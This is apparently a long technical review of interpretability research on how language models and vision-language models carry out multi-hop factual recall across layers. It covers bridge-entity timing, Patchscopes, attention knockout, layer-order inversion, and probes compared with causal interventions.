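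### When the description is a picture

A photograph can identify an entity without naming it, and some models recognise the entity but cannot recall facts about it. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) studied 14 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, in *Too Late to Recall*. Most of these models consist of an image encoder attached to an existing language model, called the backbone. The researchers first asked each model to name the entity in a picture and discarded the question if the model could not. They then asked the model for a fact about the entity, and asked the backbone the same question with the entity named in text. For models without a separate backbone, they compared the model's answers when it was given the picture with its answers when it was given the name.

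Over 1,000 questions per model, 11 of the 14 models did worse with the picture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of them, with and without a prompt to reason in writing first.

| Model | Name | Picture | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
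| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68 | 56 | 72 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |

The three LLaVA models in the table lose more than a third of their accuracy on entities they can name. Venhoff and colleagues argue that these models identify the entity too late, after the early layers where the backbone would recall facts about it.

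They support this with probes and with attribution patching, a faster approximation of activation patching. When the backbones were given a name, the answer depended on the early layers at the name and the middle to late layers at the final tokens. When the models were given a picture, only the later layers mattered in the LLaVA models, but both sets mattered in Gemma and Qwen. Probes trained to identify what was in a picture did poorly in the LLaVA models' early layers and improved sharply in the middle to late ones, but did well at all layers in Gemma and Qwen. The probes distinguished 50 categories of object, so they don't directly show when a model recognises a particular glacier or person.

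The researchers then tried to repair the LLaVA models. For each model, they took 100 questions that only the backbone had answered correctly, recorded the backbone's early MLP outputs at the name, and copied them into the vision-language model. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they copied the outputs to random positions. The early layers' contribution is therefore part of what the vision-language models lack. But the copied outputs may already contain facts about the entity, so the repair doesn't show that the model would have recalled those facts itself if it had recognised the picture sooner. The researchers also chose the position partly by how much it would favour the backbone's answer, which they did not do for the random positions.

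Back-patching tests timing more directly because it moves the model's own later states into earlier layers, but it corrected only 13%. We would expect it to do better if late identification were the whole problem, although the researchers used one fixed range of layers per model. Biran and colleagues got higher figures on text, but they counted a case as a success if any choice of layers worked. The image encoder's output also matches the backbone's word vectors poorly, so a recognised picture may still not be in the form that the early layers need.

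Reasoning in writing lets the model turn the picture into a name, which the early layers can then process as ordinary text. It closed the gap for both Pixtral models and more than half of it for LLaVA-1.5-13B, but it didn't help LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose answers often became less structured. It also helped the backbones, which had the name from the start, so only part of the improvement can come from writing the name down.

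## At which layers and words each hop is resolved

A model can recognise a picture too late to recall facts about it, and Biran and colleagues argue that something similar happens with descriptions. To find out when each hop happens, they looked for the bridge entity and the answer inside the model as it processed a question. In their example prompt, "The spouse of the performer of 'Imagine' is", the song "Imagine" is e1, John Lennon is the bridge entity and Yoko Ono is the answer.

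They focus on the last token of "Imagine" and the final token, "is". On their account, the model identifies Lennon at "Imagine" in the early layers. Attention carries that information to "is" in the middle layers, and the model gets from Lennon to Yoko Ono there in later layers.

### Choosing the questions

Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata. They chose well-documented entities as bridges and, for each entity, joined a fact that ends with it to a fact that begins with it.

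They tried two shortened prompts on each model to remove questions it could answer without composing two facts. "The spouse of the performer is" leaves out e1, so a model that still answers "Yoko Ono" may just be naming a popular person. "The spouse of 'Imagine' is" leaves out r1, and a correct answer suggests a direct link between the song and Ono. They dropped a question if the model answered either prompt correctly, which left 70,334 to 74,056 questions per model. The filter misses direct associations that the model recalls only when the prompt contains e1 and both relations.

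They then formed two groups of questions for each model. In the correct group, the model correctly answered both the two-hop question and the first hop alone. In the failed group, it answered each hop correctly on its own but got the two-hop question wrong. After they sampled by type of bridge entity, each group contained 172 to 656 questions. The six models came from the LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Pythia families.

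### Following "Imagine" through the network

The researchers read the hidden states with Patchscopes. They took the state from each layer, inserted it at every layer of the target prompt, and sampled three continuations each time. They counted a source layer as encoding Lennon if any of its continuations named him.

The table covers the correct group. Each cell gives the percentage of questions for which the search succeeded, followed by the mean first layer at which it succeeded.

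| Model (layers) | Bridge entity at e1 | Bridge entity at final token | Answer at final token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 15.3 | 73%, layer 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 34%, layer 18.2 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 37%, layer 14.3 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 46%, layer 35.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
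| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 75%, layer 11.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73%, layer 5.0 | 66%, layer 12.2 | 77%, layer 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge entity first appears at e1 in a much earlier layer, on average, than the answer does at the final token. For the early states that worked, a vocabulary projection often did not rank the bridge entity near the top. States from later layers worked almost only when the researchers inserted them after the last layer, which amounts to a vocabulary projection.

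Biran and colleagues used attention knockout to find where attention carries information from "Imagine" to "is". They set the attention score from "is" to "Imagine" to minus infinity in a window of seven neighbouring layers. This makes the attention weight zero, so "is" receives nothing from that position in those layers. If the model then stops answering "Yoko Ono", attention in that window must normally carry information the model needs from "Imagine" to "is".

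They count a question as showing transfer if any of three tests succeeded: the knockout, a Patchscopes reading of Lennon at "is", or an attention or MLP update at "is" whose vocabulary projection ranks Lennon first. At least one test succeeded for 78% to 97% of questions in the correct group, but they don't report how often the knockout alone changed the answer. On average, the first sign of transfer came at layer 10.2 in LLaMA 3 8B and layer 29.1 in LLaMA 3 70B. The knockout can't place the transfer exactly because it spans seven layers, more than a fifth of a 32-layer model.

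Blocking also cannot show what information was transferred. A model that went straight from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono would still need information from the song title, so blocking it would spoil that model's answer too. Decoding Lennon at "is" gives more specific evidence, and Patchscopes found the bridge entity there in 34% to 75% of the correct group. But "is" can also attend to "performer", so the model may have identified Lennon at this final token instead of copying that information from "Imagine".

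To see which components produce the answer, the researchers projected each attention and MLP update at "is" onto the vocabulary and checked whether the top token was the one the model went on to write. In the correct group, at least one MLP update passed this test in 18% to 69% of questions, depending on the model, and at least one attention update did in 10% to 29%. MLP updates passed more often than attention updates in all six models, whereas Geva and colleagues had found the reverse for single facts in GPT-2. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) also places the second hop in deeper MLP layers at the last token, while a single fact relies on shallow MLP layers at the subject.

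LLaMA 3 8B had the lowest rates, 18% for MLPs and 10% for attention. So in most questions no single update ranked the answer first, and the prediction must have built up over several. The updates that did rank it first came at about layers 27 and 28 on average, roughly twice the average depth at which Patchscopes first found the answer.

### Correct and failed questions

The first hop alone does not explain most of the failures. In LLaMA 3 8B, Patchscopes found the bridge entity at e1 in 46% of the questions the model answered correctly and 46% of those it failed. LLaMA 2 7B had the largest gap, with 56% for correct answers and 41% for failures, while Pythia 6.9B had a slightly higher rate for failures. The correct answer was decodable at the final token much less often when the model failed (33% to 65% of questions) than when it succeeded (71% to 86%). Still, in at least a third of failures,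 the model wrote a wrong answer even though the right one was decodable.

Timing may matter more than whether the model identifies the bridge entity at all. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at e1 at layer 11.9 on average in the failed group, three layers later than in the correct group. The delay was 2.1 layers in LLaMA 3 70B, 1.3 in Pythia 12B and 0.2 in LLaMA 2 7B. In the other two models, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in failures. The delays fit Biran and colleagues' argument that the second hop can start too late, which they tested by back-patching.

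In five of the six models, the first sign of transfer came earlier in the failed group than in the correct group. In LLaMA 3 8B it came at layer 7.5 on average, well before the mean first layer for the bridge entity. The final token may have collected information from e1 before the model had identified the bridge entity, but the difference may also come from the scoring. In the correct group, a knockout counted only if the model lost the right answer, while in the failed group any change in the generated text counted. The looser test will tend to succeed at earlier layers.

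### How far to trust the rates and layer numbers

Across both groups and all six models, Patchscopes found the bridge entity at e1 in 41% to 78% of questions. The final-token results give some idea of how often it misses an entity that is present. When a model writes "Yoko Ono", its last hidden state at "is" must specify at least the first token of her name, yet Patchscopes failed to find the answer at any layer in 14% to 29% of the correct group. If Patchscopes doesn't find Lennon at "Imagine", that is therefore only weak evidence that the model has not identified him. If the method missed bridge entities as often as it missed answers in LLaMA 3 8B, a measured rate of 46% would correspond to a true rate of about 62%. However, the miss rate at e1 could be quite different, and the model may have bypassed the bridge entity in some questions.

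Biran and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds, but their search can also produce false positives. With 32 source layers, 32 target layers and three samples for each pair, LLaMA 3 8B gets about 3,000 chances to name the bridge entity at each position. A state that represents only the song could also lead the model to recall its performer during the second run, if inserted at an early layer. These false positives would raise the decoding rate and make the first successful layer seem too early. Searching for another fact about the song, such as its album, would help show whether the model had singled out the performer.

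The mean first layers leave out every question in which the search failed, so two means in the same row of the table may describe different sets of questions. Here is an invented example with eight questions:

- In four of them, the bridge entity is decodable from layer 8 and the answer from layer 7.
- In the other four, only the answer is decodable, from layer 20.

In this case, the answer came first whenever both were decodable, even though the mean layer is 8 for the bridge entity and 13.5 for the answer. Biran and colleagues' plots of individual layers make such an extreme case unlikely. In LLaMA 2 13B, for instance, nearly all first readings of the bridge entity at e1 came in early layers. At the final token, the mean layer for three of the LLaMA models is earlier for the answer than for the bridge entity, but we can't infer the order within any one question from these means either.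 We also can't assume that the pattern extends to longer chains, which *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examines.

Layer numbers are also hard to compare between models of different depth. The mean first layer for the bridge entity at e1 is 8.9 in LLaMA 3 8B and 27.1 in LLaMA 3 70B, but these are much closer as shares of each model's depth, at 28% and 34%. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) give a reason to compare relative depth in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*. They trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The predictions worked best between layers at the same relative depth, as though the larger model had spread similar computations over more layers.

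That result comes from two models in the same family, and the relative depths may differ in other families. *ACE* (2025), which studies how to edit facts used in multi-hop recall, distinguishes MLP layers that hold the relevant facts from "query" layers that activate them. The query layers were mostly in the middle of GPT-J but in the middle to deeper part of Qwen3-8B, where some were directly below the layers they activated.

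### Evidence from newer models

Zahedi and colleagues located the transfer more precisely in the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B. They ran the question about the state containing Dallas, replacing one hidden state at a time with its counterpart from the same question about Oakland. Replacing the hidden state at the city's name changed the answer up to layer 24 and had no effect from layer 25 on. Replacing the one at the final token had no effect up to layer 24 but changed the answer from layer 25 on. The information that decides the answer therefore moves to the final token at around layer 25. That information may not be the state's name, because the copied vector also carries Oakland.

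The readings at the final token are consistent with the state being transferred there. With the Jacobian lens, "Texas" was among the top five words at that token from layer 23 and "Austin" from layer 26. The state appeared before the capital in 92% of the 25 US questions that the model answered correctly, with a median layer of 23 for the state and 27 for the capital. The layer at which the first hop appears to be resolved also depends on the type of question. With the same lens, the median at the city's name was layer 7 for US states and layer 15 for countries.

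Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested how early the bridge entity has to be available. Some questions asked who heads "the country of which [person] is a citizen." At the last token of that description, Shi replaced the hidden state with one from a neutral sentence that named the country. In Llama-3-8B, this raised accuracy from 3% to as much as 26%, close to the 33% reached when the question itself named the entity. The replacement worked best in layers 0 to 10 of this model and lost its effect in later ones. The best layers were 2 to 10 for Qwen2.5-7B and 6 to 12 for Qwen3-8B.

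The Llama result fits the timing Biran and colleagues found in LLaMA 3 8B, where the bridge entity first became decodable at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and 11.9 when it failed. The agreement is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different questions and Shi tested the instruction-tuned version of the model.

Shi also blocked all later tokens from attending to the description's last token, from a chosen layer onwards. Blocking from the early layers removed 40% to 48% of the models' correct answers. To keep at least 90% of them, Shi had to leave attention intact up to layer 24 in Qwen2.5-7B (about 86% of the model's depth), layer 18 in Llama-3-8B (about 56%) and layer 26 in Qwen3-8B (about 72%). For comparison, the transfer in Gemma came at 74%. So even among models of similar size, the last useful transfer can come just past the middle or close to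 the end. More than half of the correct answers survived the early block, perhaps because the information had already left the description in the first few layers, or because the model reached the answer without it.

Csordás and colleagues also found an early cutoff in Llama 3.1 70B, using a different test. They skipped individual layers at earlier tokens and measured how much the computation at later tokens changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had very little effect, except for some layers at the very top. The test used ten school mathematics problems, so it is only indirect evidence about factual recall.

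*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that in Claude Sonnet 4.5, replacing the bridge entity took effect about 17% earlier than replacing the answer. This supports the view that the first hop is resolved before the second, in a much more capable model than LLaMA 2. The researchers made each replacement at every token, so the result doesn't show which words matter.

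Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, looked for the attention heads that carry out the transfer in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They scored each head higher the more it mattered when the model had to infer the bridge entity, and lower the more it mattered when the prompt named that entity. They then replaced the outputs of the selected heads with average values. Doing this to the heads shared across five languages reduced the log probability of the correct answer 39 to 89 times as much as doing it to random heads in the same layers. Strengthening the shared heads corrected the answers to up to 51.7% of the questions that a model had answered correctly in English but not in another language.

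Two-hop answers clearly depend on these heads, but it is less certain that the heads carry the bridge entity. Ranking heads by their importance for two-hop questions alone gave almost the same order as the full score (correlation 0.96). Kim and colleagues also checked for the bridge entity only at layers containing language-specific heads, and did not run this check for the shared heads. At those layers, they read the whole hidden state instead of the heads' output.

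The words at which the hops occur depend on how the question is phrased. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) reversed the word order of questions from Biran and colleagues' dataset, as in "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". They found that LLaMA 2 7B gathers general information about Mozart at his name and identifies his mother at later positions, including the word "mother". Layers 7 to 20 supplied most of the information about an entity, and layers 20 to 31 picked out the particular relative.

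On 568 questions in which all three entities were people, the model favoured the correct answer in 52.3% of cases and the bridge entity in 42.4%. In the remaining 5.3%, it applied the second relation directly to e1, which in this example would give Mozart's wife. Most of Gemma's errors were also bridge entities, such as "Florida" for the capital of the state containing Tampa.

When LLaMA 2 7B stopped at the bridge entity, the final token drew heavily on the position of the first relation ("mother") at around layer 28, which left only about three layers for the second hop. Those layers did make the correct answer more likely, but the information from "mother" raised the probability of the bridge entity even more. Yu and colleagues therefore only partly agree that the second hop comes too late. In their account, the model begins that hop, but the bridge entity ends up more probable than the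 answer.

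## Do the hops always occur in order?

On average, the bridge entity in a two-hop question becomes decodable in earlier layers than the answer. This is consistent with the model working through the question one hop at a time. But in some questions with three or four hops, the answer seems to become decodable before the entities it depends on.

### The sequential hypothesis

*MQuAKE* (2023), a dataset of questions with two to four hops, includes a question about where Jacques Necker's employer has its headquarters. Necker is e1, the University of Geneva is e2 and the answer, Geneva, is e3. We can extend the chain to Switzerland, where Geneva is, and then to its capital, Bern. A question with k hops has k − 1 bridge entities, e2 to e(k), and its answer is e(k+1).

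On the sequential hypothesis, also known as the hop-aligned hypothesis, the model computes each entity from the one before it:

e(i+1) = F_i(e(i), r_i), for i = 1, ..., k

A separate group of layers carries out each step F_i. If L(e) is the layer at which the model computes entity e, then L(e2) < L(e3) < ... < L(e(k+1)). This order also has to hold across words, because the model can use a result at a later word only in layers above the one that computed it.

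For two hops, the hypothesis predicts only that the University of Geneva comes before Geneva, which a random order would satisfy half the time. With three hops, Switzerland must come third, and a random order would be right one time in 6. With four hops, Bern must come fourth, and a random order would be right one time in 24. The answer should also come later in longer chains. If each hop takes at least d layers, the answer to a k-hop question comes at least (k − 1)d layers after the first bridge entity.

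Some models do resolve the hops in order. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented facts about 500 entities. In a model that had learned to answer four-hop questions, probes could recover all three bridge entities and the answer at the last token. The researchers then replaced that token's hidden state with one from a question in which only one entity of the chain was different. Changing the first bridge entity had the most effect in layer 1, changing the second had an effect mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later entities had an effect in deeper layers. But this model had trained on about 2 million four-hop questions, 100 times the number that was enough for two-hop questions, and ordinary pretraining text is unlikely to provide that much practice.

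Yao and colleagues also prove that, for some sets of relations, k hops require at least k/(8pdH) layers, where p is the numerical precision in bits, d is the width of the hidden state and H is the number of attention heads per layer. The proof assumes that attention patterns don't depend on e1. For GPT-2, with a width of 768, 12 heads and 16-bit precision, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the theorem doesn't rule out a single layer handling all the hops in a chain of realistic length.

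There is little evidence that pretrained models use later layers for longer chains. Csordás and colleagues averaged layer numbers, weighting each layer by how much it affected computation at later tokens. On MQuAKE, with 20 questions for each number of hops, the average did not rise as hops were added. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) used a more controlled task, with chains of 2 to 10 family relations and one-word answers. In some larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, correct answers began to emerge several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference. The researchers call this limited evidence. The prompt also stated every relation, so the models did not have to recall any facts.

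### Answers that appear before their bridge entities

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu and colleagues (2026) directly tested the order of the hops on MQuAKE. They kept questions for which GPT-J or Llama 3 8B correctly answered both the whole question and each single hop. They then read the hidden states with Patchscopes, using Biran and colleagues' procedure, and recorded the first layer at which each entity could be decoded.

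States from early layers often produce random text, which may name a common country or city by chance. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the 10% of outputs for each question that were most similar to it in meaning. The table gives the mean first layers before and after this filter.

| Model and hops | Correct questions | First bridge entity at e1 | Answer at last token | First bridge entity, filtered | Answer, filtered |
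|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, two | 609 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 5.43 | 11.53 |
| Llama 3 8B, three | 330 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 4.67 | 7.44 |
| Llama 3 8B, four | 275 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 5.88 | 5.10 |
| GPT-J, two | 233 | 4.35 | 8.38 | 4.91 | 9.52 |
| GPT-J, three | 133 | 3.60 | 5.05 | 4.41 | 6.54 |
| GPT-J, four | 42 | 5.37 | 9.47 | 4.58 | 11.57 |

On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer appears on average 1.4 layers before the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. This is the only case in which the average order is inverted, and the gap shrinks to 0.8 layers with one filter and 0.2 with another that discards the least similar 90% of outputs across the whole dataset. In GPT-J, the answer comes after the first bridge entity on average, whatever the number of hops.

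Still, the Llama 3 answers appear far too early for the sequential hypothesis. In two-hop questions, the answer appears 5.5 layers after the bridge entity. If each further hop took as long, the answer would appear at about layer 15 for three hops and layer 22 for four, but the measured means are both below 5. In the unfiltered four-hop results, the order at the last token is even reversed, with the answer appearing at layer 4.2, the third bridge entity at 6.1, the second at 13.2 and the first at 19.4. The first bridge entity's late appearance there doesn't by itself violate the hypothesis, since the model may have computed it earlier at e1.

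For Llama 3, Liu and colleagues also compared the two layers within individual questions, using those where both the first bridge entity and the answer were decodable.

| Hops | Questions | Answer first | Same layer | Bridge entity first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 258 | 37.2% | 5.4% | 57.4% |
| Three | 185 | 46.0% | 12.9% | 41.1% |
| Four | 116 | 69.8% | 10.4% | 19.8% |

In more than a third of individual two-hop cases, the answer became decodable at an earlier layer than the bridge entity. Liu and colleagues report no inversion in two-hop questions, but that is true only of the means. Either the model often departs from the sequential order even with two hops, or the first decodable layer is a very noisy measure. For three hops, the two orders are about equally common, as we would expect if the measured layers were unrelated to the order of computation. For four hops, the answer came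 first more than three times as often as the bridge entity, which noise that affected both entities equally would not produce.

### Broad recall followed by selection

Liu and colleagues propose that early MLP layers recall many entities related to the question, including some from later hops, and that attention in deeper layers selects the answer. This extends Geva and colleagues' account of single-fact recall. Liu and colleagues call recall vertical when it builds up over successive layers at one word, and horizontal when it builds up across successive words. For example, by the end of a question about a country's capital, the earlier words may have made "Bern" more likely even though "Switzerland" is not yet decodable. Liu and colleagues describe this early recall as an intuition-like signal that can influence the final choice.

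They express the idea as a sum over possible routes π from the question to the answer:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(π | question) · P(answer | π, question)

One route goes through the bridge entities, and another recalls the answer directly. The equation is true of any set of routes, so it predicts nothing until someone specifies each route's weight. The hops will seem to occur in order if the first route dominates, but they may not if the second does. The account is hard to refute because it can fit either result.

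To test whether early recall affects the answer, Liu and colleagues added noise to the vector for e1 and recorded the resulting hidden states. They then ran the question without noise, inserted one noisy state at a time, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. This reverses the causal tracing of Meng and colleagues, who restored clean states in a noisy run.

In GPT-J, adding noise to early-layer states at the last few tokens did more damage than adding it at e1, and the damage grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the last tokens mattered much less than e1. The two main pieces of evidence therefore come from different models. The inverted means are from Llama 3, and the strongest effect of early recall at the end of the question is from GPT-J.

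The GPT-J result shows that something derived from e1 reaches the last tokens early and influences the answer, but this information may not be the answer itself. The intervention covered the last five tokens, some of which may belong to e1's name, because MQuAKE questions often end at or near e1, as in "the company that employed Jacques Necker?"

Adding noise to the outputs of deep attention layers at the last token also lowered the probability of the answer, especially for longer chains. This fits late selection, but a model that did the hops in order would also need attention to bring information to the last token.

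### Several candidate bridge entities at once

A model may also work with several possible bridge entities. In *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024) studied this in Llama 2 (7B and 13B), Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They used 6,547 prompts about celebrities' birthplaces, with 14 types of question, such as the capital or calling code of the country where someone was born.

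At each layer, the researchers projected the hidden state onto the vocabulary and took the scores of 117 countries. They then fitted a linear map for each question type:

a = Qb

Here b holds the scores of the countries at a middle layer, a holds the scores of the possible answers at the last layer, and Q depends on the second relation but not on the person. They fitted Q on four-fifths of the prompts and tested it on the rest. From about two-thirds of the way through the network, Q explained on average more than half of the variation in the answer scores (R² above 0.5). For the first digit of the calling code in Llama 2 13B, R² was 0.86. On average, the country scores in the middle layers predicted the final answer scores better than the answers' own scores in those layers did.

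Shalev and colleagues then took maps fitted on real celebrities and tested them on 100 invented names. The average R² was still above 0.3, so part of the relationship between countries and answers holds even when the model has no birthplace to recall.

They acknowledge that none of this shows direct causation. An Italian-sounding name could raise the scores of "Italy" and "Rome" separately, and a regression would find a strong relationship between the two scores even if the model never used the country to reach the capital. Invented names don't remove this problem, because they can sound Italian too. The calling codes are better evidence, since a name is less likely to suggest a digit directly.

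If the model does use a spread of candidates, it could still be composing the two hops in some cases where the answer appears before the intermediate fact. Suppose it assigns similar probabilities to Argentina, Chile and Peru as someone's country of birth, and the question is about that country's main language. All three candidates support "Spanish", so the answer may become clear before any one country does. Patchscopes would then detect the answer first, even though the model reached it through the countries.

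### Reasons to doubt the early readings

The wording of a long question can reveal much of the answer. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) describes this problem in synthetic chains, where the last few relations can almost determine the final entity, so a model can learn to answer from those relations without retrieving the entities in between. In MQuAKE, the phrase "the capital of the country where ..." narrows the answer to a list of capitals, and Washington, D.C. is a good guess for many questions about Americans.

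The filter doesn't remove such guesses, because it keeps the text that most resembles the question, and a guess based on the question's wording may resemble it closely. A better test would keep the relations, change e1, and check whether the original answer still appears just as early.

The way questions were selected could also make inversion more common in longer chains. Llama 3 correctly answered 275 of the 672 four-hop questions for which it knew each individual fact, and GPT-J answered 42 of 220. These correctly answered questions may include an unusually large share that are easy to guess. Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer without e1 or without the first relation, whereas Liu and colleagues required only correct answers.

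Patchscopes samples many continuations, which makes common names more likely to appear by chance, and its target prompt already favours countries and nationalities. Suppose, for illustration, that each continuation has a 0.1% chance of naming the United States regardless of the hidden state. With 32 target layers and three samples for each, every source layer produces 96 continuations, so the name has a 38% chance of appearing by accident within the first five source layers. A bridge entity such as the University of Geneva would rarely appear this way.

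As with two-hop questions, Patchscopes can miss an entity at first or recall it only during the second run, so the model may not have computed the entity at the first layer where it can be decoded. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont et al., 2026) shows that training also affects when facts become readable. A looped transformer passes its hidden states through the same block of layers several times. When training scored only the output of the last loop, single facts became readable gradually, and later in models that had memorised facts about more people. When training scored every loop, with a separate readout for each, almost all the information was readable after the first loop.

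### Which version of the sequential view survives

The evidence from pretrained models doesn't support the claim that entities become readable one after another in a fixed order on every question. But if a model uses a bridge entity to reach the answer, the information about that entity must exist before the layers that use it. This follows from how a transformer works. An early guess at the answer is consistent with this requirement, because the model may combine that guess with what it later derives from the bridge entity. The model could also carry forward several candidates for the bridge entity instead of a single name.

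The best causal evidence for this narrower view comes from synthetic facts. Massoli and colleagues studied ten-hop chains in a looped transformer and replaced only the part of one hidden state that a probe associated with the current entity. This changed the next entities in the chain within one more loop, and it also changed the final answer. When the replacement came from a chain that had reached the same entity through a different relation, the model still gave the original answer in more than 99.5% of cases.

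GPT-J and Llama 3 8B are also far weaker than current models. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, an informal test from September 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a looped transformer, can answer some four- and five-hop questions without writing any steps. On one chain that ended at a chemical element, its accuracy was 100% when the question named Belgrade. Accuracy fell to 70% when the model had to work out Belgrade from the Danube, 62% when it started from the city of Ulm, and 20% when the question described Ulm as Einstein's birthplace. The correct answer was the same each time, so guessing from the final relations alone would not explain the decline.

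## Readable is not the same as used

Most of the evidence about the order of the hops comes from reading entities out of hidden states. Suppose a model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of the country where Lyon is, and a probe finds "France" at one position in the question. Before we can conclude that the model used France at that position, four things have to be true:

1. From the hidden state at that position, the probe can name the country of cities that were absent from its training data.
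2. The state represents the country, and not only traces of the city's name from which a probe could work out the country.
3. Later layers read the country from that position.
4. What they read there changes the answer.

A probe's accuracy establishes only the first. The second can be false because names contain hints, and "Osaka" looks Japanese to anyone who has seen many Japanese names. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, the input vectors for a city's name, before any layer had processed them, were enough to pick the right country out of 25 for 38% of cities, compared with 4% by guessing. The third and fourth are false if the country is a by-product. Attention carries a lot of information about earlier words to later positions, and the model may never use some of it.

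Probes can fail to detect even a large difference in how models reach their answers. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) compared models that seemed to compose two facts with models that seemed to have memorised every two-hop answer. The two groups differed in how they generalised and in how many answers they could learn, but supervised probes recovered the bridge entity no better from the first group than from the second.

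A probe and the model may also rely on different information. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke the hidden states of a Gemma 2 model into features, directions that each tend to represent one thing. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed the output in up to 27% of cases. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed it in 6%, and removing random features changed it in 1%.

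### Swapping one city for another

Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, measured readability and use at the same positions of the same two-hop question. After three worked examples, Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model, had to complete "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The city is e1, the country is the bridge entity and the capital is e3. Shalev Merin kept 1,038 cities in 25 countries for which the model got both the country and the two-hop question right. Before this selection, it answered 98% of the two-hop questions correctly.

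Shalev Merin measured readability by averaging the hidden states of some cities in each country, then assigning each remaining city to the country with the nearest average. To measure use, Shalev Merin replaced the whole hidden state at one position and one layer with the state from a question about a city in another country. This whole-state swap succeeds if the model then gives the other country's capital.

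| After layer | Country readable at the city's last token | Swap there succeeds | Country readable at the prompt's last token | Swap there succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54% | 82–84% | 25% | 0–5% |
| 8 | 94–96% | 82–84% | 81% | 0–5% |
| 12 | 94–96% | 82–84% | 92–100% | 0–5% |
| 16 | 94–96% | 72% | 92–100% | 0–5% |
| 20 | 94–96% | 58% | 92–100% | 0–5% |
| 24 | 94–96% | 0% | 92–100% | 100% |

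From layer 12 to layer 20, the country is about as readable at the prompt's last token as it is at the city's name. But swapping the hidden state at the city's name usually changes the answer, while swapping it at the last token almost never does. After layer 24, the country is still just as readable at the city's name, but the model has already used that information and no longer draws on it there.

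The copied state also identifies the other city, as in the swaps between Dallas and Oakland. That may be why over 80% of swaps worked at layer 4, even though the country was readable there for only 54% of cities.

### Swapping only the country

To isolate the country, Shalev Merin replaced only part of the hidden state. The 25 country averages differ from one another along 24 directions, which together form the country's subspace. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors along those directions, the intervention, called a clamp, is:

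h_new = h + U Uᵀ (h_other − h)

Here h is the hidden state in the original question and h_other is the hidden state in the question about the other city. Multiplying their difference by Uᵀ gives its components along the country's directions, and multiplying by U turns those components into a change to the hidden state. Everything outside the subspace stays the same, including whatever distinguishes Lyon from Marseille.

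The country averages could still contain hints from the spelling of the names, so Shalev Merin built a second subspace from the input vectors of the names' tokens and removed it from the country's subspace. After the removal, 99% of the country's subspace remained.

Shalev Merin set the layers and pass marks in advance, then applied the clamp after layers 8, 12 and 16 of the same run. The table shows the percentage of the 1,038 pairs in which the answer became the other country's capital.

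| What is replaced | At the city's last token | At the prompt's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 85% | 0% |
| Country's subspace, name hints removed | 79% | 0% |
| Name hints only | 0% | 0% |
| Random directions | 0% | 0% |

Most of the effect of the whole-state swap therefore comes from the directions that separate countries. If the model had gone straight from "Lyon" to "Paris" without using those directions, the clamp should not have changed the answer. When both cities were in the same country, the clamp changed answers no more often than random directions did. Shalev Merin also took the country's component from the state at a person's name and inserted it at the city's token. This worked in 52% of cases, so cities and people seem to share at least part of the representation.

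A remaining confound is that directions that separate 25 countries also separate their 25 capitals, since each country has exactly one. The prompt mentions "capital" before the city, so the state at "Lyon" could already contain something about Paris. Shalev Merin removed the name's hints from the subspace, but not the answer's. Testing a second relation whose answers several countries share, such as official language, would help separate the country from the answer. Researchers at Anthropic addressed the same question by swapping individual features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

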